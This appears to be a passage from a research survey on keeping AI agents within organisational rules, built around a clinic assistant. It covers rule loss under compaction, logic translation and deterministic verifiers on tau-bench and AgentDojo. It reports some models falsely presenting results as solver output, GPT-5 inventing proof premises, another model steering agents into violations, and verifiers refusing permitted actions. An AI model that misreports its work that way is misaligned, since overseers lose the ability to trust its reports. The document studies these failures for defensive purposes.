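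*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) found a larger contrast using 300 invented company policies. Six models, including GPT-4o, broke a stated rule in fewer than 4% of cases when a user simply asked them to. After two to four harmless requests, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 7.9%. When another model steered the conversation towards a violation over up to seven turns, the rates rose to between 25% and 84%. The steering model had up to five attempts at each rule and needed only one success, which inflates these last rates.

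The suite is one of the broadest collections of realistic company rules, but it also provides little evidence about conditional permissions, the kind of rule that matters most here. Varshney and colleagues tested only prohibitions and excluded rules that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as a permission to give medical advice if a physician has authorised it. The exclusion is understandable, because a judge who sees only the dialogue can't tell whether the physician agreed.

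A capable model probably follows one simple rule about as well after a dozen ordinary turns as it does at the start. It is more likely to break a rule when it has several to follow, when the conversation is much longer, or when the user keeps challenging a rule. None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which may do better.

### When a summary drops the rule

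Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a dialogue with a summary, can remove a rule that the model was following. According to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking such summaries, compaction is routine, and agent systems do it well before they reach the input limit because models become less accurate as their input grows.

Rules get lost partly because of the instructions for writing summaries. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 of these prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most call for decisions and next steps, which don't include a standing rule that hasn't come up recently. Some designs are safer. For example, the prompt in *RECAP* (2026) also calls for constraints, and the software keeps the original task prompt in full.

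In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often models break a rule that has disappeared this way. Seven models worked as agents under a rule such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The rule appeared early in the conversation, not in the system prompt. After a series of ordinary tasks, the user asked for something the rule forbade. With the whole conversation in view, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

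The violations occurred because the rule was missing from the summaries. By majority vote, three language models judged the rule absent from 63 of the 81 summaries they checked. Agents broke the rule in 40% of those 63 cases and in none of the other 18. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it committed violations in 60% of runs. Restoring the rule reduced the rate to zero.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, three different agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs. When GLM-5.1 worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke them in 53% of runs. A clinic could therefore test its assistant thoroughly and still have it break rules because a different model summarizes the conversation.

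Chen deliberately set a tight word limit on the summaries, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for every product. With a limit of 300 words instead of 15, 88% of summaries kept the rule, up from 23%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Compaction raised violations most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for general safety norms, which models often follow without instructions. In the clinic, a model's training might partly replace r1, since models already tend to be careful with personal data. Training is less likely to replace r3, which is more unusual.

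*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) found similar losses on much longer tasks with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no work derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

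Compacting an agent's conversation earlier did not measurably change the task scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. A developer who looks only at scores could easily miss the loss of a rule.

Zahn and Chana tested whether a model could recall 20 project decisions after repeated summarising of the conversation that contained them. Each decision came up once in 88 turns and was deliberately unusual, such as allowing seven retries instead of the customary three. With the full conversation available, the model got all 20 right. After one, two and three rounds of summarising, it got 91%, 62% and 46% right. It generally went back to the customary choice without reporting that anything was missing. The paper promotes their own storage system as the remedy, so they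 have an interest in the result, but the decline fits what Chen and Salle and colleagues found.

The clinic's four rules are in its system prompt, which helps protect them from being lost in compaction. When Chen put a rule in a system message that the software preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. The facts arrive during the dialogue, so they lack this protection. If a summary leaves out the patient's objection, the assistant may release the record even though r3 is still in its prompt. If it leaves out the clinician's verification, the assistant refuses and somebody has to verify the clinician again.

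Conditions that a user sets during the conversation can be lost in the same way. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, COMPINT, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. That instruction contains a conditional permission because it allows deletion once the user confirms.

### Reminders that go out of date

One remedy is to store the rules separately and put them back into the model's input. Chen did this after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. The agents also completed 99% of a set of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompacted conversation, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the drop in violations.

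Zhu and Yuan tried a more elaborate version that lists the active rules at every turn, puts each rule in a form a program can check, and allows up to two retries if a reply fails the check. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4%. Averaged over the models, the list alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens.

But a list like this is accurate only if it reflects the latest rule changes. In another test, a user explicitly cancelled or changed a rule, such as by asking for replies to end in "DONE" instead of "END". Seven models then each continued five such dialogues, with or without a record of the active rules.

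| What the model had | Followed the old rule | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue only | 1 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| The dialogue and an outdated record | 26 of 35 | 7 of 35 |
| The dialogue and an updated record | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |

With the outdated record, models enforced the superseded rule in 74.3% of cases, although the user's correction was still in the conversation. With no record, they almost always handled the change correctly. An outdated record can therefore be worse than none. If the clinic revoked r2 but left it on the list, the assistant might well continue to share records. The test was small and its changes were explicit, so it doesn't show that models can manage without a record when a revocation is vague or far back.

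Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, propose giving each rule a version number, a scope, a priority and an expiry date. Software would also keep a list of revocations and check important actions against the current version, so that an agent couldn't rely on an old copy. They mainly argue for this design and don't test whether it prevents the errors that Zhu and Yuan observed.

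For the clinic, the record would need to contain the rules and the current facts, not just the latest verdict, because the verdict could go out of date even if the rules stayed the same. If an update misses a vaguely worded objection, the record will contain the wrong facts at every later turn.

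## Translating written rules into logic

Even with a record of the current rules and facts, the language model still has to work out the verdict. A *solver*, a program that derives what follows from formal rules and facts, could do this instead, with the model only translating the rules from English into logic. Researchers call this translation *autoformalization*. This approach helps only if models translate rules better than they apply them.

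### From a sentence to a program

For the clinic, the work has five steps:

1. Split the text into provisions. r2 and r3 might arrive as one sentence: "The assistant may share records with a verified treating clinician unless the patient objects."
2. Choose *predicates*, the names for the facts and acts that the rules mention, such as v, n and s.
3. Write a formal rule for each provision, and rank the rules that conflict.
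4. Encode the case, for example by adding v to the fact base at turn 2.
5. Run the solver.

A model can do the first four steps from a single prompt or one at a time. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Its prompt first has the model identify who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule allows it. The model then spells out in plain English what the rule leaves unstated, such as what a road marking means for a driver who wants to overtake. It writes the logic after these two steps.

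The clinic needs to do the first three steps only once for each version of its rules, so a person could check the result. But the case changes with every new fact, and nobody can check by hand how every patient's remark is encoded.

### A consistent program with the wrong meaning

A model could translate "unless the patient objects" in at least three ways. The table shows each translation's verdict on sharing with a verified clinician when there is no emergency. All three translations include r1, which r2 outranks.

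| Translation | Patient has objected | Patient has agreed | Nobody has asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibition: v, n ⇒ₒ ¬s | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| A permission not to share: v, n ⇒ₚ ¬s | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| An extra condition in r2: v, ¬n ⇒ₚ s | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

The second translation is wrong because it makes the sentence mean that the assistant *need not* share once the patient objects. In defeasible deontic logic, a permission not to share doesn't conflict with a permission to share, so r2 still defeats r1 and the program wrongly allows the assistant to release the record at turns 3 and 5. The solver reports no error, and the program gives the right verdict at the other four turns and on seven of the eight possible fact bases, so a few spot checks would probably miss the problem.

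The first and third translations are both defensible, but they give different results when nobody has asked the patient. The English sentence fits either one, so someone at the clinic has to decide which is right, and they might not notice the choice until someone translates the rule into logic.

### Translating a consumer code

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models translate the complaint-handling sections of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code into logic. Experienced people reportedly translate only four or five pages a day. The study compared eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, using a prompt with step-by-step instructions and three solved examples. It also tried giving a model all the provisions at once, training GPT-4o on other sections of the code, and having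 one model choose the predicates while another wrote the rules.

The researchers judged the output with six questions. Did the rules cover the whole provision? Was each rule valid in form, and right in meaning? Did it use obligation, permission and prohibition correctly? Were its conditions right, and its predicate names sensible? They also compared some of the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same text:

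| Setup | Rules written | Conclusion matches an expert rule | Conditions match too |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one provision at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, one provision at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one provision at a time | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| o4-mini, all provisions at once | 47 | 41 | 36 |
| GPT-4o after training, best setting | 45 | 41 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 for predicates, GPT-4o for rules | 44 | 36 | 29 |

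The best setups fully matched 36 of the 52 expert rules, or 69%. In this comparison, the models never confused obligation, permission and prohibition, although a permission to close a complaint had become an obligation under an early version of the prompt. They had more trouble with conditions, which didn't match in 5 to 11 of the rules with a matching conclusion. That is a serious weakness for conditional permissions, because the condition determines when the permission ends.

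Some of these mismatches aren't errors. The comparison paired each model rule with at most one expert rule, so a model that correctly split one expert rule into two lost credit. Experts also disagree. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Even after they agreed on a common set of terms, only 26% to 53% of their rules corresponded in meaning. A 69% match with one set of expert rules may therefore be about as close as another expert would get.

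Other errors are easier to recognise. One provision allows a company to close a complaint *only* with the consumer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. One translation included all four permissions but omitted the general prohibition, so closing a complaint without consent was weakly permitted. The clinic example would have the same error if it included r2 but not r1.

The program would need a ranking as well as the prohibition. Horner and colleagues left rankings out of the study because they seldom came up in the text. Without a ranking, the prohibition and the permission block each other, and closing a complaint *with* consent is only weakly permitted.

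The models also used different names for the same thing. Where the expert rules always used "resolvable15Days", most models switched between alternatives such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". A solver treats these as unrelated. If r2 used "verifiedClinician" and r3 used "clinicianVerified", and the fact base contained only the first, r3 would never apply and the assistant would ignore every objection. When given a list of earlier names, the models reused names more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

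### Prolog on tax, baggage, immigration and housing rules

Horner and colleagues didn't run their rules on cases, so their study can't show whether translation improves verdicts. DeonticBench, the collection of tax, baggage, immigration and housing problems, allows that comparison. Dou and colleagues had each model answer directly or write a Prolog program, with or without first seeing examples. They tested the models on hard subsets of 28 to 80 cases.

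The table shows three of the eight general-purpose models. The columns for tax amounts and baggage fees show accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it is within a dollar. The other columns show *macro-F1*, which averages separate scores for the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced set.

| Model | Method | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Tax claims | Immigration | Housing |
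|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | direct | 15.9 | 28.4 | 54.0 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| | Prolog | 44.0 | 40.2 | 20.2 | 65.9 | 41.2 |
| | Prolog with examples | 33.1 | 52.3 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | direct | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| | Prolog | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| | Prolog with examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | direct | 32.1 | 12.8 | 66.5 | 53.1 | 25.7 |
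| | Prolog | 8.7 | 4.6 | 27.2 | 35.8 | 43.5 |
| | Prolog with examples | 0.7 | 22.9 | 37.8 | 24.4 | 38.6 |

The abstract reports best results of 44.4% on tax amounts (o3) and 46.6 on housing (GPT-4.1), both with Prolog. The detailed results include slightly higher scores, 45.8% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 46.8 for GPT-5.1.

Prolog's effect depended on the task and the model. On housing, it helped all eight general-purpose models. On tax claims, seven of the eight did better by answering directly. On tax amounts, it seems to have helped GPT-5.1 and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. But with only 35 cases and margins of error of about 15 points either way, Claude's loss could be due to chance.

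The low scores come from problems selected for difficulty, so they don't mean that these models get most tax or housing questions wrong. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every problem, and kept a problem as a candidate if any of the six failed. After people removed unclear cases, the researchers put some of the remaining problems into the hard subsets. A problem that all six programs solved was excluded, even if every direct answer to it was wrong. This biases the comparison against Prolog, which may partly explain its poor scores on tax claims and makes its advantage on housing more impressive. Direct answers on housing scored between 17 and 32, so far below chance that the cases must either mislead models systematically or include some wrong labels.

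On the baggage rules, Prolog did worse than direct answers for seven of the eight models when they had no examples, but better for all eight when they did, with o3 reaching 90.8%. The baggage rules are the same in every case, so an example program probably contained a correct translation of rules the model needed again. The clinic's rules are also the same in every conversation, so it would make sense to translate them once, have a person check the result, and leave the model to encode only the facts.

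Dou and colleagues also examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. On housing, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. On tax amounts, the largest group came from wrong facts about the case, such as a taxpayer's filing status. Programming bugs were rare except on immigration. Prolog also produced more unusable answers than direct prompting, because some programs didn't run. The scoring counts these as wrong, but in a clinic they would be safer than other errors, because the assistant could refuse to answer or ask a person.

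More reasoning effort didn't reliably help on tax amounts. Training helped a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, on some tasks, but it still scored below 10% on tax amounts. The study's newest general-purpose models date from late 2025, so the results don't show what the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models would gain from Prolog.

### Correcting a program from the solver's output

A model can revise its program after seeing the output. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models write programs for a solver called Clingo, check the results, and then either approve the program or revise it, up to ten times. The programs used *answer-set programming*, a language with negation as failure, so "may share if verified and not objected" permits sharing, once verified, until someone records an objection.

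A program can have several *answer sets*, each a coherent set of conclusions. For example, if r3 and r4 were unranked, a programmer could encode the conflict so that one answer set permits sharing and the other forbids it. A cautious clinic would release a record only if every answer set permitted it.

Ishay and Lee tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The first two rows below come from MultiLogicNMR, a benchmark of default rules and exceptions. The last row comes from BoardgameQA, in which rules conflict and the text states which take priority. The figures are averages over the five models.

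| Task | Model alone | With answer-set solver | With SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold in every answer set? | 59.0% | 90.5% | 35.8% |
| Does it hold in at least one? | 52.9% | 81.0% | 35.0% |
| Conflicts with stated priorities | 84.7% | 82.4% | 60.1% |

The gains on default reasoning are large, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every question in the first row right. Most of the improvement came before any revision, since the first programs already averaged about 80% on both parts. Revision helped more on BoardgameQA, where it raised the average from 57.6% to 82.4%.

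BoardgameQA is the closest of these tasks to the clinic's ranked rules, and the solver brought no overall gain there. One weak model, DeepSeek V3, fell from 71.3% to 44.0% and pulled the average down, while the average for the other four rose from 88.0% to 92.0%. Ishay and Lee suggest that when a text states its priorities, models can learn a simple procedure for applying them, or may have seen the questions in training. For a clinic with four ranked rules, a solver is therefore unlikely to improve a capable model's verdicts by much.

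The last column shows how much the choice of logic matters. SMT solvers use ordinary logic, in which new information can add conclusions but never remove them. The models often answered "unknown" because the solver does not assume that an exception is absent. Only the answer-set runs included a short guide to the language, but answer-set programs did about as well on these tasks without the guide.

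Ordinary logic can still represent the clinic's rules if someone first works out what the ranking implies. The four rules together permit sharing exactly when

e ∨ (v ∧ ¬n),

that is, in an emergency, or when the clinician is verified and the patient has not objected. The formula is easy to check, but it doesn't show which rule decided the case, and somebody would have to work it out again whenever the clinic added a rule. The solver would also need a definite yes or no for each fact.

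Feedback from the solver fixes syntax errors much better than it fixes wrong solutions. On three sets of logic puzzles, revision cut the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose slightly, from 117 to 127, partly because some repaired programs now ran but were still wrong. Across all the tasks, 5% of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved were incorrect, as were 37% of those that DeepSeek V3 approved. The mistaken permission in the clinic's program would also produce no error message, so the model would have to detect that the verdict was wrong, which requires the understanding it lacked when it wrote the rule.

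### When the model has the last word

*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver differently. A model picks out the relevant rules, summarises the concepts and facts, and writes a program for ErgoAI, a system that supports exceptions and priorities. The software drops any rule that doesn't compile. The model, rather than the solver, then determines whether a claim follows, is contradicted, or is left open, using the remaining program and any answers from the solver.

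They tested six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1, on contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Their method beat the best ordinary prompt in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and subject, and the average gain across all 24 was 2.9 percentage points. Smaller models gained the most. On claims involving exceptions, the gain was at most 5.5 points, with a small loss on contracts.

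These gains don't show that the programs were correct. One sample program concerns a game rule that creatures can't willingly end a move in another creature's space. The claim to test was that a character, Nyssa, may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is zero. The model's program lets any creature with a speed above zero end its move in an ally's space. It turns a prohibition into a permission, as in the clinic example, by copying in the claim it was supposed to test. Another sample program turns a tax provision about stepparents into a rule about a parent's siblings.

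A model that reads a faulty program alongside its other notes might detect the error and ignore the program, but it can also ignore a correct one. Dropping rules that don't compile is also risky, because the clinic could lose r3 to a misplaced bracket and the program would still run without errors.

### Is a sound solver enough?

The case for using a solver often comes down to saying that the solver is sound, so the verdict must be right. Written out in full, the argument needs more premises:

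1. The solver derives only what follows from its program.
2. The program means the same as the written rules.
3. The terms in the rules are precise enough for every condition to be clearly met or not met.
4. The facts in the program are the facts of the case.
5. The assistant reports the solver's verdict.
6. Therefore, the assistant's verdict is the one the written rules require.

Soundness guarantees only the first premise, which is the least doubtful. The tax errors in DeonticBench show that the facts can be wrong even when the rules are right. LOGicalThought gives up the fifth premise by design, but that premise can also fail by accident. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models sometimes presented results as solver output without running the code. A clinic can prevent this by having ordinary software run the solver and pass on the result.

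Faithful translation is harder to ensure. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes programs that won't run from programs that run but encode the wrong meaning, and only the first kind is easy to detect automatically. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) makes the same point about proofs, which a computer can confirm as valid even when their premises misstate the English text. GPT-5 sometimes invented premises while constructing a proof, which the researchers could catch by comparing its output at different stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises at the start, and a second language model used as a judge missed the errors.

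In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) propose a check that needs no expert translation. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried it with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on two Texas legal codes, adding a step that tries to repair whichever translation caused a mismatch. Rules that still failed the check changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed.

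Agreement is evidence of a faithful translation, but if a model misreads a sentence, both logical versions may contain the same mistake. If it reads "unless the patient objects" as a permission not to share, its English translation of the first version might be "If the patient objects, the assistant does not have to share the record." Translating that sentence back into logic gives the same formula. A person at the clinic who read the sentence would probably spot the error, so the English version may be as useful as the equivalence test.

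For rules this short, the person who wrote them can also check the program's verdicts on all eight fact bases. The mistaken permission would appear in one of them, where the program permits sharing with a verified clinician despite an objection and no emergency. With twenty yes-or-no facts instead of three, there would be over a million fact bases to check.

The clinic can also ask whoever wrote its rules what they mean, which gives it an advantage over anyone who translates legislation. Horner and colleagues point out that every formal version of a law is an interpretation, and that only a court can give an authoritative one, and only for the provisions that come before it.

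### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

The clinic's program treats "there is an emergency" as either true or false. A patient who has stopped breathing is an emergency and a request to reschedule a check-up isn't, but other cases are less clear, such as a patient who will run out of insulin tomorrow or a surgeon who needs the record within the hour to keep an operating slot.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described general terms as having a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt". *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts his example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Lawmakers often leave terms open on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that words such as "reasonable" give courts discretion to decide case by case. Defining such words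 in advance would remove that discretion.

Some rules are much easier to formalize than others. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts tax and data protection among the tractable areas and constitutional interpretation among the intractable ones. The clinic's rules are about data protection, but r4 depends on an open term, so even a tractable area can contain terms that are hard to formalize.

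The clinic could define "emergency", for example as a situation that the doctor on duty has declared to be one. The program can then look up whether the doctor has declared an emergency, but the rule has changed. If the doctor is busy with the patient and declares nothing, r4 doesn't apply, even though anyone present would call it an emergency. The clinic may prefer this definition, because a stranger can easily type "it's an emergency" and a released record can't be recalled.

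The clinic could instead keep the open term and have someone judge each case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australian commentators think a provision requiring judgement needs a human decision-maker. The clinic could let the language model decide, but the verdict would then depend on how the model reads the situation, and the solver would guarantee only the later steps.

A solver can at least show when the judgement about whether there is an emergency affects the verdict. The software can run the program once with e true and once with e false, and ask a person only if the verdicts differ. At turns 2 and 6 the verdicts are the same, because the clinician is verified and no objection stands. At turns 1, 3 and 5, the record's release would depend on whether there is an emergency, which no translation of the rules could settle in advance.

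## Checking actions with programs and solvers

The verifier between the clinic's assistant and its records can be a program that derives verdicts from the rules. Such a verifier is *deterministic* if the same tool call and the same recorded facts always produce the same verdict.

### One request through a verifier

At turn 5 the emergency has ended, the patient's objection still stands, and Dr Shah, the verified clinician, asks for the record again. The assistant released it a few messages ago and now generates the same tool call. Then:

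1. The software that runs the assistant's tools holds the call back.
2. The verifier looks up the rules about releasing records, which are r1 to r4.
3. It reads the recorded facts. The identity check at turn 2 returned a match, so v holds. The patient's message at turn 3 set n, and nothing has cleared it. The ward's system has closed the emergency, so e doesn't hold.
4. It evaluates the rules on those facts. r3 applies and outranks r2, and r4 doesn't apply.
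5. It refuses the call, and the assistant gets an error message that cites r3.

If the assistant sends the same call at turn 6, n no longer holds and the call goes through. The assistant's reasoning affects neither verdict. Even if it had written "the patient is happy for me to share this" at turn 5, the record would not have been shared.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Researchers often test such verifiers on τ-bench, published in 2024, or its 2025 successor, τ²-bench. In both, one language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, and another plays the customer. τ²-bench adds a phone company. The agent's prompt contains a written policy, and the agent has tools to read and change a database. Success depends mainly on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state.

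The airline policy contains a conditional permission much like r2. The agent may cancel a reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool enforces none of these conditions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call such tools "policy-permissive" in *Reason Less, Verify More*. When they ran GPT-4o-mini on the 50 airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

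The usual score is *pass^k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k trials. If an agent solves a task in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. A task solved in four trials out of five scores 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and zero for k = 5. GPT-4o-mini's average was 29.6% for k = 1 but only 8.0% for k = 5. The larger values of k matter more to a clinic, since a patient gets little comfort from an assistant that respects an objection four times out of five.

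### Five designs

The main differences between verifiers are in who writes the rules and what supplies the facts.

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, had language models write the checking code. Their system, ToolGuard, first matches policy passages to the tools they apply to and generates examples of permitted and forbidden requests. It turns the examples into tests, then rewrites the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. A person can review the result. The best code passed an average of 82% of hand-written tests when people had matched the passages to the tools, and 75% when a model had. Crashes partway through the code caused more failures on permitted actions than on forbidden ones.

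Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used the solver Z3 and found they couldn't leave translating the policy into rules to a model. One automatic version allowed cancellation within 24 hours but didn't forbid it later, which is like giving the clinic r2 without r1. They corrected the rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark and checking what went wrong. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, and Z3 checks whether the call is consistent with the policy.

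Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks themselves. One blocks ineligible cancellations, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. The checks use the call's arguments and the system's state, without a language model.

In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 writes the verifiers from the policy. In one version, it also writes a formal specification and a proof, checked by the Lean system, that each verifier agrees with the specification, so a person needs to review only the specification. interwhen can interrupt a model's reasoning as well as its tool calls. It uses a language model to extract facts that aren't in a structured form.

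*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) restricts what a model may write the most. A small model, gemma-4-26B, chooses conditions from a fixed list that people have programmed, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and attaches them to tools. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the runs.

A program then looks for rules that can't work. In the retail policy, the instruction "authenticate the user" had become a ban on using any tool before authentication, including the two tools that perform it. Without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules would not have worked.

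NOMOS also replays its rules on old conversations to find rules that run but are wrong. The phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler had turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. In the replay, this rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

### Violations stopped and permitted actions refused

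The table compares each agent with and without its verifier. Task success is for k = 1. The rows don't form a ranking, because the agents, tasks and measures all differ.

| Verifier | Tasks | Violations | Permitted actions refused | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | 22 airline | no separate count | no live count | 45.0% → 68.5% |
| Winston and colleagues | 50 airline | invalid changes: about half → 29% | fewer correct changes made | slightly higher |
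| Reddy and colleagues | 50 airline | 242 correct refusals | 60 wrong refusals | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| interwhen, policy rules only | 114 telecom | safety score on another test: 48.8% → 58.3% | some, where the policy is vague | 32.2% → 42.1% |
| NOMOS | 50 airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | 4 clear errors in 43 refusals checked | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS | 114 retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | no clear errors in 66 refusals checked | 52.4% → 50.2% |

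ToolGuard's 22 tasks are the ones where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. They are a good test of whether ToolGuard stops violations, but they leave out the other 28 airline tasks, where unnecessary refusals would do the most damage. Winston and colleagues seem to count a change as invalid when it isn't one of the benchmark's expected changes, so some of the remaining 29% may be ordinary mistakes that no policy rule forbids.

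A deterministic check can be consistently wrong. In refusal counts pooled across several runs, Reddy and colleagues' baggage check was wrong in 40 of 42 refusals, while their cancellation check was right in all 161. Nearly all of the improvement in task success came from the cancellation check.

Many of NOMOS's refusals depend on how one reads the policy. The agent must obtain the customer's "yes" before changing the database, and NOMOS treats each "yes" as permission for a single change. According to a frontier model's review of the refusals, one "yes" could cover a whole announced batch. This difference in reading accounts for 18 of the 43 airline refusals and 30 of the 66 retail refusals, none of which the table counts as clear errors. If one "yes" does cover a batch, violations still fall from 36.8% to 2.6% of airline changes and from 13.6% to 5.3% of retail changes.

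The four clear errors came from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS applied it to customers who wanted to keep their flights and upgrade the cabin, which another part of the policy allows. Yu and colleagues had also checked the refusals against a set of rules written by hand. Those rules gave the same result for all 228 airline refusals tested, because the people who wrote them had made the same mistake.

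### Why task success can rise

An agent can solve more of the airline tasks when a program blocks some of its requests, because a forbidden change usually makes the final database wrong, and preventing it can turn a failure into a success. Reddy and colleagues found that success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. The difference on the other 24 could be due to chance.

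Some of the gain comes from tasks where the agent should change nothing. Yu and colleagues also ran NOMOS's airline rules with Llama-3.3-70B, and the model's success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the verifier, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. A clinic whose assistant mostly receives legitimate requests shouldn't expect the same benefit.

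The results were weaker in retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Neither NOMOS nor a set of checks by Reddy and colleagues improved task success there, but NOMOS reduced the number of successful runs that contained a violation from 52 to 11. The benchmark had counted runs with violations as solved because the database ended in the correct state, although the agent had often made a change without the customer's confirmation.

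Rules can block much more legitimate work when an agent has to act on things it discovers. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents and messages contain an attacker's instructions. Several of their rules let the agent write only to people, channels or addresses that the user had named. In the workplace-chat tasks, this reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, from 90.5% to 14.3%. An agent asked to act on a colleague's message often has to use a link or channel that the user never mentioned, and the rule can't distinguish such a link from one supplied by an attacker.

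In the banking tasks, the corresponding loss was only 8.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The clinic's tasks are probably more like the banking ones, since a clinician usually names the patient and the recipient. An instruction such as "send this to whoever referred the patient" would cause trouble because it doesn't name the recipient.

### Where the facts come from

A verifier can't enforce r3 if the patient's objection is missing from its input. Getting the facts right is harder than evaluating the rules, and the five designs handle it differently.

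Winston and colleagues use a language model to extract the facts. This allows for free text, but the solver, despite its exact rules, then depends on another model's interpretation of the conversation. If GPT-4o doesn't classify "I'd rather my old doctor didn't hear about this" as an objection, Z3 will apply the rules correctly but reach the wrong verdict.

Missing facts are also a risk, because Z3 allows a call if at least one set of values for the unknown facts satisfies the policy. People list in advance which facts GPT-4o must supply for each tool. If the clinic's list omitted objections, Z3 could fill in that there were none.

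NOMOS makes the choice explicit with two kinds of rule. A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while its condition holds, so a missing fact lets the call through, whereas a *precondition* blocks the call until its condition holds, so a missing fact stops it. A precondition would therefore be the safer translation of "unless the patient objects", since it also blocks sharing when nobody has asked the patient. Reddy and colleagues' system has a more general weakness of this sort, because it lets a call proceed when a check crashes, and a clinic would want the call blocked.

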